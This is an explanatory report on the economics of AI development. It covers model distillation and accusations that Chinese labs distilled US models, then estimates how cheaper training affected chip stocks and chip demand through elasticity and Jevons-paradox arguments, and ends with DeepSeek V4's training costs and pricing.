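A follower that builds on an open-weight model can skip pre-training, which was 96 percent of the cost of V3's run. DeepSeek showed how far this can go when it fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. Epoch AI now puts these at about 4 billion tokens, a little below its earlier estimate. Alibaba had pre-trained its largest Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens, or 4,500 times as many. For the version with 32 billion parameters, one pass through the examples takes:

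6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached when training V3, this is about 550 GPU-hours, or $1,100 at $2 an hour. The table compares the resulting models with R1 on AIME, MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on R1's examples | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
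| | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The $1,100 understates the cost of making a model that nearly matches R1 in mathematics, because Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the base model and DeepSeek had paid to develop the model that wrote the training examples. Anyone who works this way also depends on other companies continuing to publish their models. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta, which once campaigned for open models, has wavered.

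### What distillation saves

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, as DeepSeek did with Qwen. The developer sends questions to an existing model, the teacher, and fine-tunes the new model, the student, on the answers. The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's work or to write practice problems for reinforcement learning. In the original, stricter sense, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, but a rival that buys access to a closed model usually gets only the text, without those probabilities.

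Distillation mainly removes the cost of making training data. Without a teacher model, a developer has to pay experts to write good answers or have its own model find them by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing. With distillation, the developer still needs a base model strong enough to learn from the teacher's answers.

It is normal for a company to distil its own models. OpenAI distils its large models into cheaper "mini" versions, and people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5's only about 56 percent of the time. However, the mini models do worse on tests that require recalling many facts.

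The overall saving in computing from distillation is hard to estimate. Judging by the fine-tuned Qwen models, distillation reduces the pre-training needed to reach a given score by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests using a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. Epoch AI concluded from this patchy evidence that a distilled model could probably reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model kept the teacher's full range of abilities at a hundredth of the size.

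### Did DeepSeek distil its rivals' models?

Two days after chip stocks fell, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

DeepSeek responded when it published the Nature paper that September. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, which include text written by other AI systems. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but other laboratories'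 attempts to repeat the work suggested to him that DeepSeek's method did not need them. DeepSeek has not published its training data, and its statement about reasoning examples does not rule out training on other kinds of output from OpenAI's models.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1 percent, to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek targeted Claude's reasoning, used Claude to grade answers, and had it produce versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

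Even 150,000 exchanges are enough to affect post-training, though they could hardly account for a base model's abilities. Epoch AI assumed about 10,000 tokens per exchange when it estimated how much MiniMax had collected. At that length, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of V3's pre-training text but more than a third of the text DeepSeek used to fine-tune the Qwen models. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign, so its report does not show that Claude helped train the original V3 or R1.

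The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI made a separate accusation that month in a memo to a congressional committee. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work to train R1's successor and was disguising its requests.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. They called the $5.6 million training figure for DeepSeek's V3 misleading because it left out the "true cost" of distilled data. They also claimed that DeepSeek's distillation campaign had contributed to V3 and R1, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

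The timing makes that claim doubtful for the original V3 and R1. Apart from some versions of GPT-4, every model on the agencies' list of DeepSeek's targets came out after R1. The newer American models could have helped with the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but the $5.6 million was the cost of the December 2024 version of V3.

The money DeepSeek might have paid for other companies' outputs was probably small. The agencies reported billions of tokens for the six companies together. OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens of GPT-4o's output in late 2024, so 10 billion tokens would have cost $100,000. DeepSeek would have had to buy more than 550 billion tokens to double the cost of V3's training run. "True cost" could instead include a share of what OpenAI spent on building the teacher model, which would be far more. But the agencies gave no figure, and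 SecureWorld noted that they had done no cost accounting of their own.

Distillation also cannot explain why V3's training run took so few GPU-hours, because a token takes the same computing to process whether a person or a model wrote it. Good answers from another model could have made V3 more capable for the same money, so any undisclosed help would show up in its performance.

China rejected the accusations. An embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and none of the six companies had responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said developers everywhere, including in the US, use distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

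Outsiders have looked for signs of copying in the models themselves. One method is to identify words and phrases that a model overuses and compare them with those that other models overuse. By this test, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's, but Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give this evidence. Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5, often identifies itself as Claude, though Denain and Wu noted that it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

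More accusations have followed. Anthropic has accused operators linked to Alibaba (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*), and OpenAI has accused Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). These accusations make it fairly likely that distilling American models became common among Chinese developers. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* pointed out that the published figures do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that China's efficiency gains clearly "did not rest on engineering alone". That view is therefore easier to defend for recent models than for V3 and R1.

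At least one large Chinese developer seems to have done without distillation. In 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is also much richer than most of the companies the US has accused of distillation.

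### Why copied answers may fail on long tasks

A model that works as an agent, for instance by writing and testing a program, may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. Taboga argues that imitation works badly for such tasks because the student has learned from situations its teacher encountered, and the teacher rarely made the student's mistakes. After a mistake, the student is in a situation it has never seen, so it is likely to make another.

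Suppose the student has a small probability ε of departing from what the teacher would do at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a student model has a 1 percent chance of going astray at each step, its chance of going astray at some point is about 10 percent in a 10-step task, 63 percent in a 100-step task, and over 99 percent in a 500-step task. To have a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without going astray, it could go astray only about once per 10,000 steps.

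Reinforcement learning helps because the model practises in situations its own mistakes created. If it still errs on 1 percent of steps but recovers from nine errors out of ten, it makes an unrecovered error on 0.1 percent of steps. Its chance of failing a 100-step task falls from 63 percent to under 10 percent.

The formula overstates the difficulty in some ways. Many departures from the teacher model's behaviour are harmless, since there is often more than one good way to do a task. A follower can also distil first, then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to recover from its mistakes. This saves on data, but the follower still has to build practice environments and pay for the training. Companies can make copying harder by hiding their models' intermediate reasoning, which is more useful to a student model than the final answers.

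Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects when it was released in July 2026. The US agencies had accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's outputs. According to Taboga, Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied this. Even if the accusation is true, Moonshot probably added a good deal of reinforcement learning of its own.

### Can followers close a tenfold gap in computing?

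Epoch AI doubts that copying lets poorer labs keep pace with the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A method that doubles everyone's efficiency does not narrow that gap. To catch up, the poorer labs need methods that help them much more than they help the leaders.

Companies that are catching up could invent better methods than the leaders. A shortage of chips may encourage them to try risky ideas, and DeepSeek's compressed attention shows that they can produce important ones. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes computing power, and some ideas save more computation in larger training runs. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of computing power, developed the modern language model, the scaling laws and the first reasoning models.

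Copying methods does not give poorer companies much of an advantage either, because richer ones can copy them too. Epoch AI cites economic research which found that a firm's market value rises by 2 or 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. That benefit is real but far too small to make up for having a tenth of the computing power. Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new model on the day it came out might still need three months to train its own, while the leader kept working.

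There is little direct evidence that followers save on experiments. If they did, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing than of OpenAI's. The share seems larger at MiniMax but not clearly larger at Z.ai, and Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to answer the question.

Distillation is different because it helps the laboratory with the weaker model more. Epoch AI guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it, but said that its evidence was limited and that another breakthrough like reasoning models might change this. The leaders could also reserve their best models for their own use or for selected customers, so followers would have to distill from older ones.

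Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, said in an April 2026 memo that copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but could sell similar models for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Moonshot's K3 is a harder case for the sceptics. When it was released, three months after Epoch AI's essay, it ranked third in the world on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But K3 is a large model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3.

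Much poorer companies have also reached the rankings. 李's *AI价格战愈演愈烈，入场壁垒也在下降* reports that in September 2026 the investment bank Jefferies found four new names among the 14 leading models tracked by Artificial Analysis. One came from Sapiens AI of Singapore, which had raised about $20 million in total. Another came from Motif Technologies of South Korea, which had raised about $16.6 million in its latest funding round. The other two came from a university in the United Arab Emirates and from Apodex, an American company with a research team in Singapore.

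Jefferies thought distillation lowered the cost of entry and would be very hard to block. 李 said some newcomers had built on open models instead of repeating the leaders' large training runs. Neither point shows how any of the four models was made. The sums raised are also an imperfect guide to cost, since a company may have earlier funding, revenue or free computing from a government.

Jefferies and Epoch AI can both be right because they are answering different questions. Twenty million dollars may now pay for a model in the top 14 but fall far short of the cost of the best one. 李 says the gap between the cost of entering the market and the cost of being the best is widening.

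### What a cheap copy says about the cost of being first

Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas for teaching a model to reason. Each costs $10 million to test, only one works, and nobody knows which. If the laboratory tests them one at a time in random order, it will need an average of 5.5 tests, or $55 million, to find the one that works. A follower that knows which idea worked spends $10 million. The follower looks more than five times as efficient, even if its engineers are no better.

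The follower's $10 million still shows that the successful method is not expensive in itself, and that the leader could have paid about the same had it known what to do. Similarly, the $294,000 for R1 is good evidence of what it cost to turn V3 into a reasoning model with a method that worked, but it is almost no help in estimating what OpenAI spent to discover that such training was worthwhile. It also excludes the cost of ideas that failed everywhere, because no company releases a model built on them.

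A company can lead in one area and follow in another. DeepSeek followed OpenAI in reasoning, but it was first with compressed attention. Companies that now copy compressed attention from DeepSeek's papers save money the same way DeepSeek did with reasoning.

Cheap copying makes existing frontier models affordable to many more companies, but it could make investors less willing to fund the next one. A leader has less time to earn back its spending on experiments if followers can sell something similar within months. Epoch AI noted that leaders would have less reason to do research if copying removed the need for experiments. Jefferies worried that falling prices would make it harder for the industry to earn a return on its investment in computing.

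## Why did chip stocks fall in January 2025, and did demand for chips fall too?

Chip stocks fell because investors concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips if they could train models as cheaply as DeepSeek said it had. Demand for chips then rose. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026. It is much less clear whether cheaper AI caused any of that growth.

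### The fall on 27 January

Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on Monday 27 January 2025. The company lost $589 billion in market value according to Bloomberg (carried by The Edge Singapore), or $593 billion according to Reuters (reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). By either count, it was at the time the largest one-day loss for any company on the US stock market. Nvidia also held the previous record, a loss of about $279 billion in September 2024.

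Shares in other companies that supply AI data centres also fell heavily. Broadcom lost 17.4 percent and Marvell 19.1 percent, while the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX) of chip companies lost 9.1 percent. ASML, the Dutch company that makes chip-making machines, fell 7 percent. Shares in electricity companies fell too. They had soared because investors expected data centres to need enormous amounts of power. One of these companies, Vistra, fell more than 25 percent, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*.

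Companies that buy AI chips did much better than chip stocks. Meta rose 1.9 percent and Amazon rose 0.2 percent, while Microsoft fell 2.1 percent and Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 4.2 percent. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell only 1.5 percent.

Investors also seem to have expected R1 to benefit companies that use AI. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, compared US companies that were more exposed to generative AI before R1's release with those that were less exposed. After allowing for ordinary market movements, the more exposed companies gained an average of 1.2 percent relative to the others. The gain was larger for companies that were short of finance, which fits the idea that a free model lowers the cost of adopting AI.

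Part of the fall reversed quickly. Of two chip companies that had lost more than 16 percent on Monday, one regained about 8 percent on Tuesday and the other about 2 percent, Morningstar reported. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, made up its losses within days, according to Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak*. A year later, Nvidia's shares were up 60 percent.

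### Why investors took a week to react

DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month before the selloff and released R1 a week before it, but investors were focused on other news at first. On 22 January, two days after R1's release, AI stocks rallied because President Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres.

Sherwood News' *A quick and dirty timeline of the market’s DeepSeekFreak* (2025) collects the press coverage from those days. On 22 January, Dow Jones mentioned R1 in an article about a new ByteDance model. On 23 January, Nature reported that scientists were thrilled with R1. On Saturday 25 January, the Wall Street Journal compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the $100 million to $1 billion that Amodei had given as the cost of building a model. The next day, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (The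 Week, 2025). By Monday, DeepSeek's free app had passed ChatGPT to become the top app in Apple's US app store. US markets had been closed since Friday afternoon, so Monday was the first chance most investors had to act on the weekend's news.

Hardly any of this information about costs was new. The figure the Wall Street Journal repeated had been public since December, when it referred to a chatbot that few people outside the field had heard of. By late January, newspapers were applying it to a reasoning model that was as good as o1 and that anyone could try on a phone.

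Moonshot's Kimi K3 moved share prices almost immediately when it came out in July 2026. By then investors knew that a Chinese model could affect their investments.

### What investors inferred

Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek's success "could mean less demand for chips", as well as less need for new power plants and data centres. We can set out the reasoning in four steps:

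1. DeepSeek trained a model close to the frontier with far fewer GPU-hours than its rivals had used.
2. Other developers can adopt the same methods.
3. A model of a given quality will therefore need fewer chips.
4. Developers will therefore buy fewer chips.

The first three steps are mostly sound. V3 took one-eleventh as many GPU-hours to train as Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek published its methods. Training costs were indeed falling, though investors who knew how fast should have been less surprised than they were.

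The fourth step also requires that people not respond to cheaper AI by making and using much more of it. If each model needs a quarter as many chips but developers train four times as many models, chip sales stay the same. The same applies to running the models. A company might use AI to answer ten times as many customer emails once each answer costs a tenth as much.

Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 1.5, a 1 percent fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 1.5 percent. With a constant elasticity, the quantity Q depends on the price p as follows, where A is a constant:

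Q = A × p^(−e)

Spending is price times quantity, or A × p^(1−e). If the price falls by a factor of k, to p ÷ k, spending is multiplied by:

k^(e−1)

The same expression gives the change in total computing, provided the price fell because each task now needs only 1/k as much computing. The number of tasks rises by a factor of k^e and each takes 1/k as much, so the total is multiplied by k^(e−1).

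| Elasticity | Use of AI after a fourfold fall in cost | Computing needed after a fourfold fall | Computing needed after a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.5 times | 0.3 times |
| 1 | 4 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 4.6 times | 1.15 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 2 times | 3.2 times |

Economists call the rise in use the rebound effect, and it happens in every row of the table. When the rebound is large enough to increase total consumption of the resource, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The paradox requires an elasticity above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, people use twice as much AI but developers need only half as many chips, so a boom in AI use would not by itself have proved the sellers of Nvidia shares wrong.

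Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expected demand to be highly elastic. He invoked the Jevons paradox and predicted that AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres, so he had reason to hope demand would grow. Stacy Rasgon, who covers chip companies for Bernstein Research, said the selloff seemed "overblown".

SemiAnalysis thought that talk of the Jevons paradox was overhyped but closer to reality than the idea that the world now had too many chips. Four days after chip stocks fell, it reported that DeepSeek's models had already pushed up prices for the H100 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A glut of chips should have pushed those prices down. This was early evidence from a few weeks of a volatile market, but it suggested that demand for chips had risen even though Nvidia's share price had fallen.

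Investors had reason to sell even if they were unsure of the four steps, because a share price depends on profits expected over many years. Nvidia had gained nearly $3 trillion in value in the previous three years (Fortune, 2025) on very high expectations. If investors saw a one-in-three chance that cheap training would halve Nvidia's future profits, and otherwise expected no change, its shares should fall by a third of 50 percent, or about 17 percent.

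### The second shock, after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, and share prices fell again. Taboga compared this fall with the one in January 2025. Both models came close to the best American ones, but only R1 was claimed to have exceptionally low costs. If fear of cheap training explains the January fall, chip companies' shares should have fallen less in July.

K3 was cheaper than the leading American models, though its long answers narrowed the gap. Moonshot charged $15 for a million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 generated about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests compiled by Artificial Analysis, roughly twice as many as the median model. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. It cost $712 with GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

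| | R1: 24 to 27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but Nvidia fell much less in July. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), lost the most. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-ranked open-weight model until K3 overtook it. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish open-weight models, but they have large businesses besides AI, and none lost more than 1.3 percent.

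Taboga concludes that investors treated R1 as news about how many chips AI needs and K3 as news about how many companies can supply a good model at the existing price. A new supplier mainly hurts companies that sell a similar model and little else.

The study measures each change between the closing prices on the first and last dates. January 24 was a Friday, so the January figures cover one trading day, while the July figures cover two. Taboga did not subtract the movements that would have been normal on those days. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July, chip stocks were also falling for other reasons, and the war between the US and Iran had flared up again. Taboga warns that the figures are descriptive and do not estimate what either model caused. They are not upper limits either, because good news elsewhere could have offset part of a model's effect.

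The contrast between the two columns is also less complete than it looks. MiniMax and Zhipu only listed their shares in January 2026, so nobody can know whether or how far they would have fallen in response to R1 a year earlier.

Chip stocks were falling before K3. On 23 June, the Nasdaq 100 fell 3 percent because investors doubted that the large data-centre companies would earn enough on their AI spending, according to *Chip Stocks Hold Selloff* (Joaquim, 2026). On 17 July, the SOX entered a bear market, which usually means a fall of at least 20 percent from a recent high. Bloomberg, again in The Edge Singapore, said that K3 had triggered the selling, but the SOX fell only 5.8 percent over Taboga's two days, so most of the decline must have come earlier. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) said more cautiously that K3 seemed to make an existing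 selloff worse. The chipmaker TSMC fell 7 percent that Friday despite reporting a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit.

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026. It performed close to the frontier, and by July it cost $0.87 per million output tokens. Gordon noted that V4 did not shock markets as much as its predecessor had. A cheap model was no longer a surprise, and investors had watched chip sales grow for more than a year since R1.

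### What happened to demand

Nvidia's revenue for the three months to April 2026 was $82 billion, up from $44 billion a year earlier, Taboga reports. In November 2026 the company reported revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure for a year earlier, with about 93 percent coming from data centres, according to Xinhua.

Its biggest customers also raised their capital expenditure. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those plans total as much as $740 billion, 80 percent more than in 2025. Some of the money pays for buildings, power equipment and things unrelated to AI, but cheaper model training had clearly not led these companies to cut back.

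The use of AI models grew even faster. Taboga estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from four US developers (trillion tokens) | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

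The four developers are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Total traffic grew about 110-fold in 18 months. The four lost most of their market share in the last six months of that period, but customers still used their closed models almost 40 times as much as in January 2025.

OpenRouter's token counts overstate the growth of AI use as a whole, because the marketplace was also gaining customers. They are also a poor guide to the number of chips in use, because customers were moving towards cheap Chinese models, and a small, efficient model needs much less computing per token than a large one. The revenue and spending figures are better evidence about chips.

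Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted to subscribe. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it for millions of people still takes many chips.

### Was this the Jevons paradox?

Taboga calls the growth in chip sales the "Jevons paradox in practice". In a Jevons paradox, total use of a resource rises because the resource has become more efficient to use. Use of AI computing has risen. But to show that efficiency caused the rise, we would need to know how many chips companies would have bought if AI had not become cheaper, and we have no such case to compare with.

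Demand also grew for several other reasons. Models became much more capable, so people wanted them for tasks that earlier models could not do at any price. Reasoning models and agents also use far more tokens per task than the chatbots of 2024. Lower prices partly explain this, since few customers would pay for long chains of reasoning at 2023 rates, but developers also discovered that longer reasoning gives better answers. AI companies were also competing for the lead, and investors were willing to fund them.

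Nvidia's $44 billion quarter began around the day of the selloff. Companies order data centres one to two years before they need them, so much of that quarter's revenue must have come from orders that customers placed before they had heard of R1.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on these other causes. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency rises fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, so that k is 8 over 18 months. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew by a factor of 2.6 between the quarter ending in April 2025 and the one it reported in November 2026. Let g be the factor by which demand would have grown for other reasons. Then:

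2.6 = g × 8^(e−1)

If nothing else raised demand, g is 1 and the elasticity is about 1.5, a strong Jevons effect. If demand would have doubled anyway, the elasticity is 1.1 and the effect is weak. If it would have tripled, the elasticity is 0.9, and chip sales were lower than they would have been without the greater efficiency. Nobody knows g, so the sales figures are consistent with both the investors' reasoning in January 2025 and Nadella's.

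*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the elasticity directly, using data from OpenRouter, where several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices. It compares how the sellers' daily traffic changed with their prices. Because the model is identical, differences in quality between models cannot distort the result. The paper's preferred estimate is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.7 and 1.5.

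The elasticity of demand for AI in general is probably lower than that estimate of 1.11. When one seller cuts its price, it mostly takes customers from others who offer the same model, and those customers may not use any more AI than before. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues read their result as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run.

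Evidence from OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 has the same limitation. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent, and attributed the cuts to efficiency gains, some of which its larger model Sol had found. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna on the marketplace rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold during discounts from 27 July to 14 August. If customers paid a fifth of the old price for Luna, they spent almost three times as much on it. But most of the market share that OpenAI gained came from other developers' models, so much of the increase came from customers switching to OpenAI.

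Demand could respond much more to lower prices over several years, because companies need time to decide what to use AI for and to rebuild their software around it. Demirer and colleagues do not rule out a Jevons paradox over longer periods. They found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, while the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly steady during 2025. Customers kept moving to better models instead of keeping the savings. A study that compares sellers of one model over a few months cannot measure this shift.

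*State of AI* (2026), which examined 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that overall demand responded little to price because businesses with important tasks kept paying for expensive models. But when some small, fast models became very cheap, people used them for so many more tasks that total consumption rose sharply. The Jevons paradox may therefore apply only to cheap models used in bulk, though the study describes patterns of use and does not isolate the effect of price.

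### Doubts about returns in 2026

In January 2025, investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. By mid-2026, they were more worried that companies would buy the chips and fail to earn the money back. High demand does not rule out that second outcome, because demand for chips can grow rapidly while the return on each one falls.

The effect of cheaper AI on chip demand depends on why the price falls. Suppose it falls to a quarter of its previous level because models need a quarter as much computing, and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5. Customers then use eight times as much AI and spend twice as much on it. AI providers need twice as many chips, and their revenue per chip stays the same. If competition forces the same price cut and models are no more efficient, customers still spend twice as much, but providers need eight times as many chips. Nvidia sells far more chips,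 and providers earn a quarter as much revenue from each one.

AI became cheaper in 2026 because models became more efficient and more companies competed to sell them. Jefferies pointed to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released that September at an average price of $0.20 per million tokens, 74 percent less than the previous version. According to 李's account of the bank's report, part of that drop came from a design that needs about a quarter less of the fast memory attached to AI chips. Jefferies also attributed falling prices to the number of companies offering similar models, including seven large providers in the US. The leading developers were trying to escape this competition by charging more for their newest and most capable models.

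Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that rising bills had led some companies to limit their use of AI and look for cheaper models. Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and reportedly saved several million dollars. Taboga reports one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. One would expect bills to rise as prices fall if the elasticity of demand is above 1, but customers who respond by rationing AI may not keep spending at that rate.

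Investors sold shares in chip companies even when the companies' results were excellent. In late July 2026, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix reported that its quarterly profit had grown sixfold, and its shares then fell 19 percent, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026). Most of the affected stocks were still up for the year. Data-centre owners were under more direct financial pressure. The Next Web reported that by October, Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

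Jefferies did not expect demand for computing to collapse. It thought AI companies would eventually merge, share facilities and use their chips more fully to limit capital spending. It expected the leaders to keep building in the meantime, because a company that stopped could lose its technical lead.

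## Why did DeepSeek raise billions after training so cheaply?

DeepSeek seems to have raised the money mainly to buy computing power, very little of which goes to the final training run of a new model. The training runs for its new V4 models probably cost tens of millions of dollars. High-Flyer funded the company until 2026, when DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan (some $23 billion) in two rounds. That year it also planned a data centre that would draw about a gigawatt of power, and reportedly began preparing a stock market listing.

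If efficient methods let a developer do without capital, DeepSeek should have been among the first to benefit. Whether its fundraising is evidence against that idea depends on what the money is for.

### What V4 cost to train

DeepSeek released previews of two models in April 2026, the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. The company's paper on them, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), does not state the GPU-hours or cost of training in its abstract, introduction or description of pre-training. The V3 report gave both in its introduction.

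The six-operations rule still allows a rough estimate, because DeepSeek published the number of active parameters and the amount of training text.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pre-training operations (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
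| Pre-training cost at V3's cost per operation | $5.3 million | $4.0 million | $15.7 million |

The estimates for the two V4 runs add up to about $20 million, but the true figure could easily be higher. DeepSeek trained V4 on passages of up to a million tokens, and the rule leaves out much of the arithmetic that attention needs for long passages. V4's training was also less smooth than V3's. The model's prediction errors sometimes jumped, and the engineers had to go back to earlier saved copies. One of their remedies slowed training by about 20 percent while it was on. But even if the true cost were double the estimate, pre-training both models would have cost only about $40 million.

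Post-training probably cost much more than the $10,000 DeepSeek reported for V3. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

V4-Pro took about three times as much computing to pre-train as V3, which came out 16 months earlier. Computing therefore grew a little over twofold a year, close to the 2.4-fold yearly rise in cost that Cottier and colleagues found among frontier models. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that DeepSeek's training runs are growing about as fast as those of other frontier developers, from a much lower starting point. At that rate, DeepSeek would need about five years to reach a $1 billion training run.

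DeepSeek's own assessment was that V4-Pro trailed the best American models by three to six months on reasoning tests.

### Low prices bring in little money

V4-Flash is very cheap to run. Artificial Analysis put its average cost at 3 cents per test, compared with 86 cents for Kimi K3, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026). It was also weaker, scoring 50 on the firm's index, while K3 scored 57 and the best American models scored higher still.

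Some of the saving comes from a new form of attention. In a million-token conversation, V4-Flash uses a tenth as many operations per token as V3.2, a late-2025 successor to V3, and 7 percent as much memory for earlier tokens.

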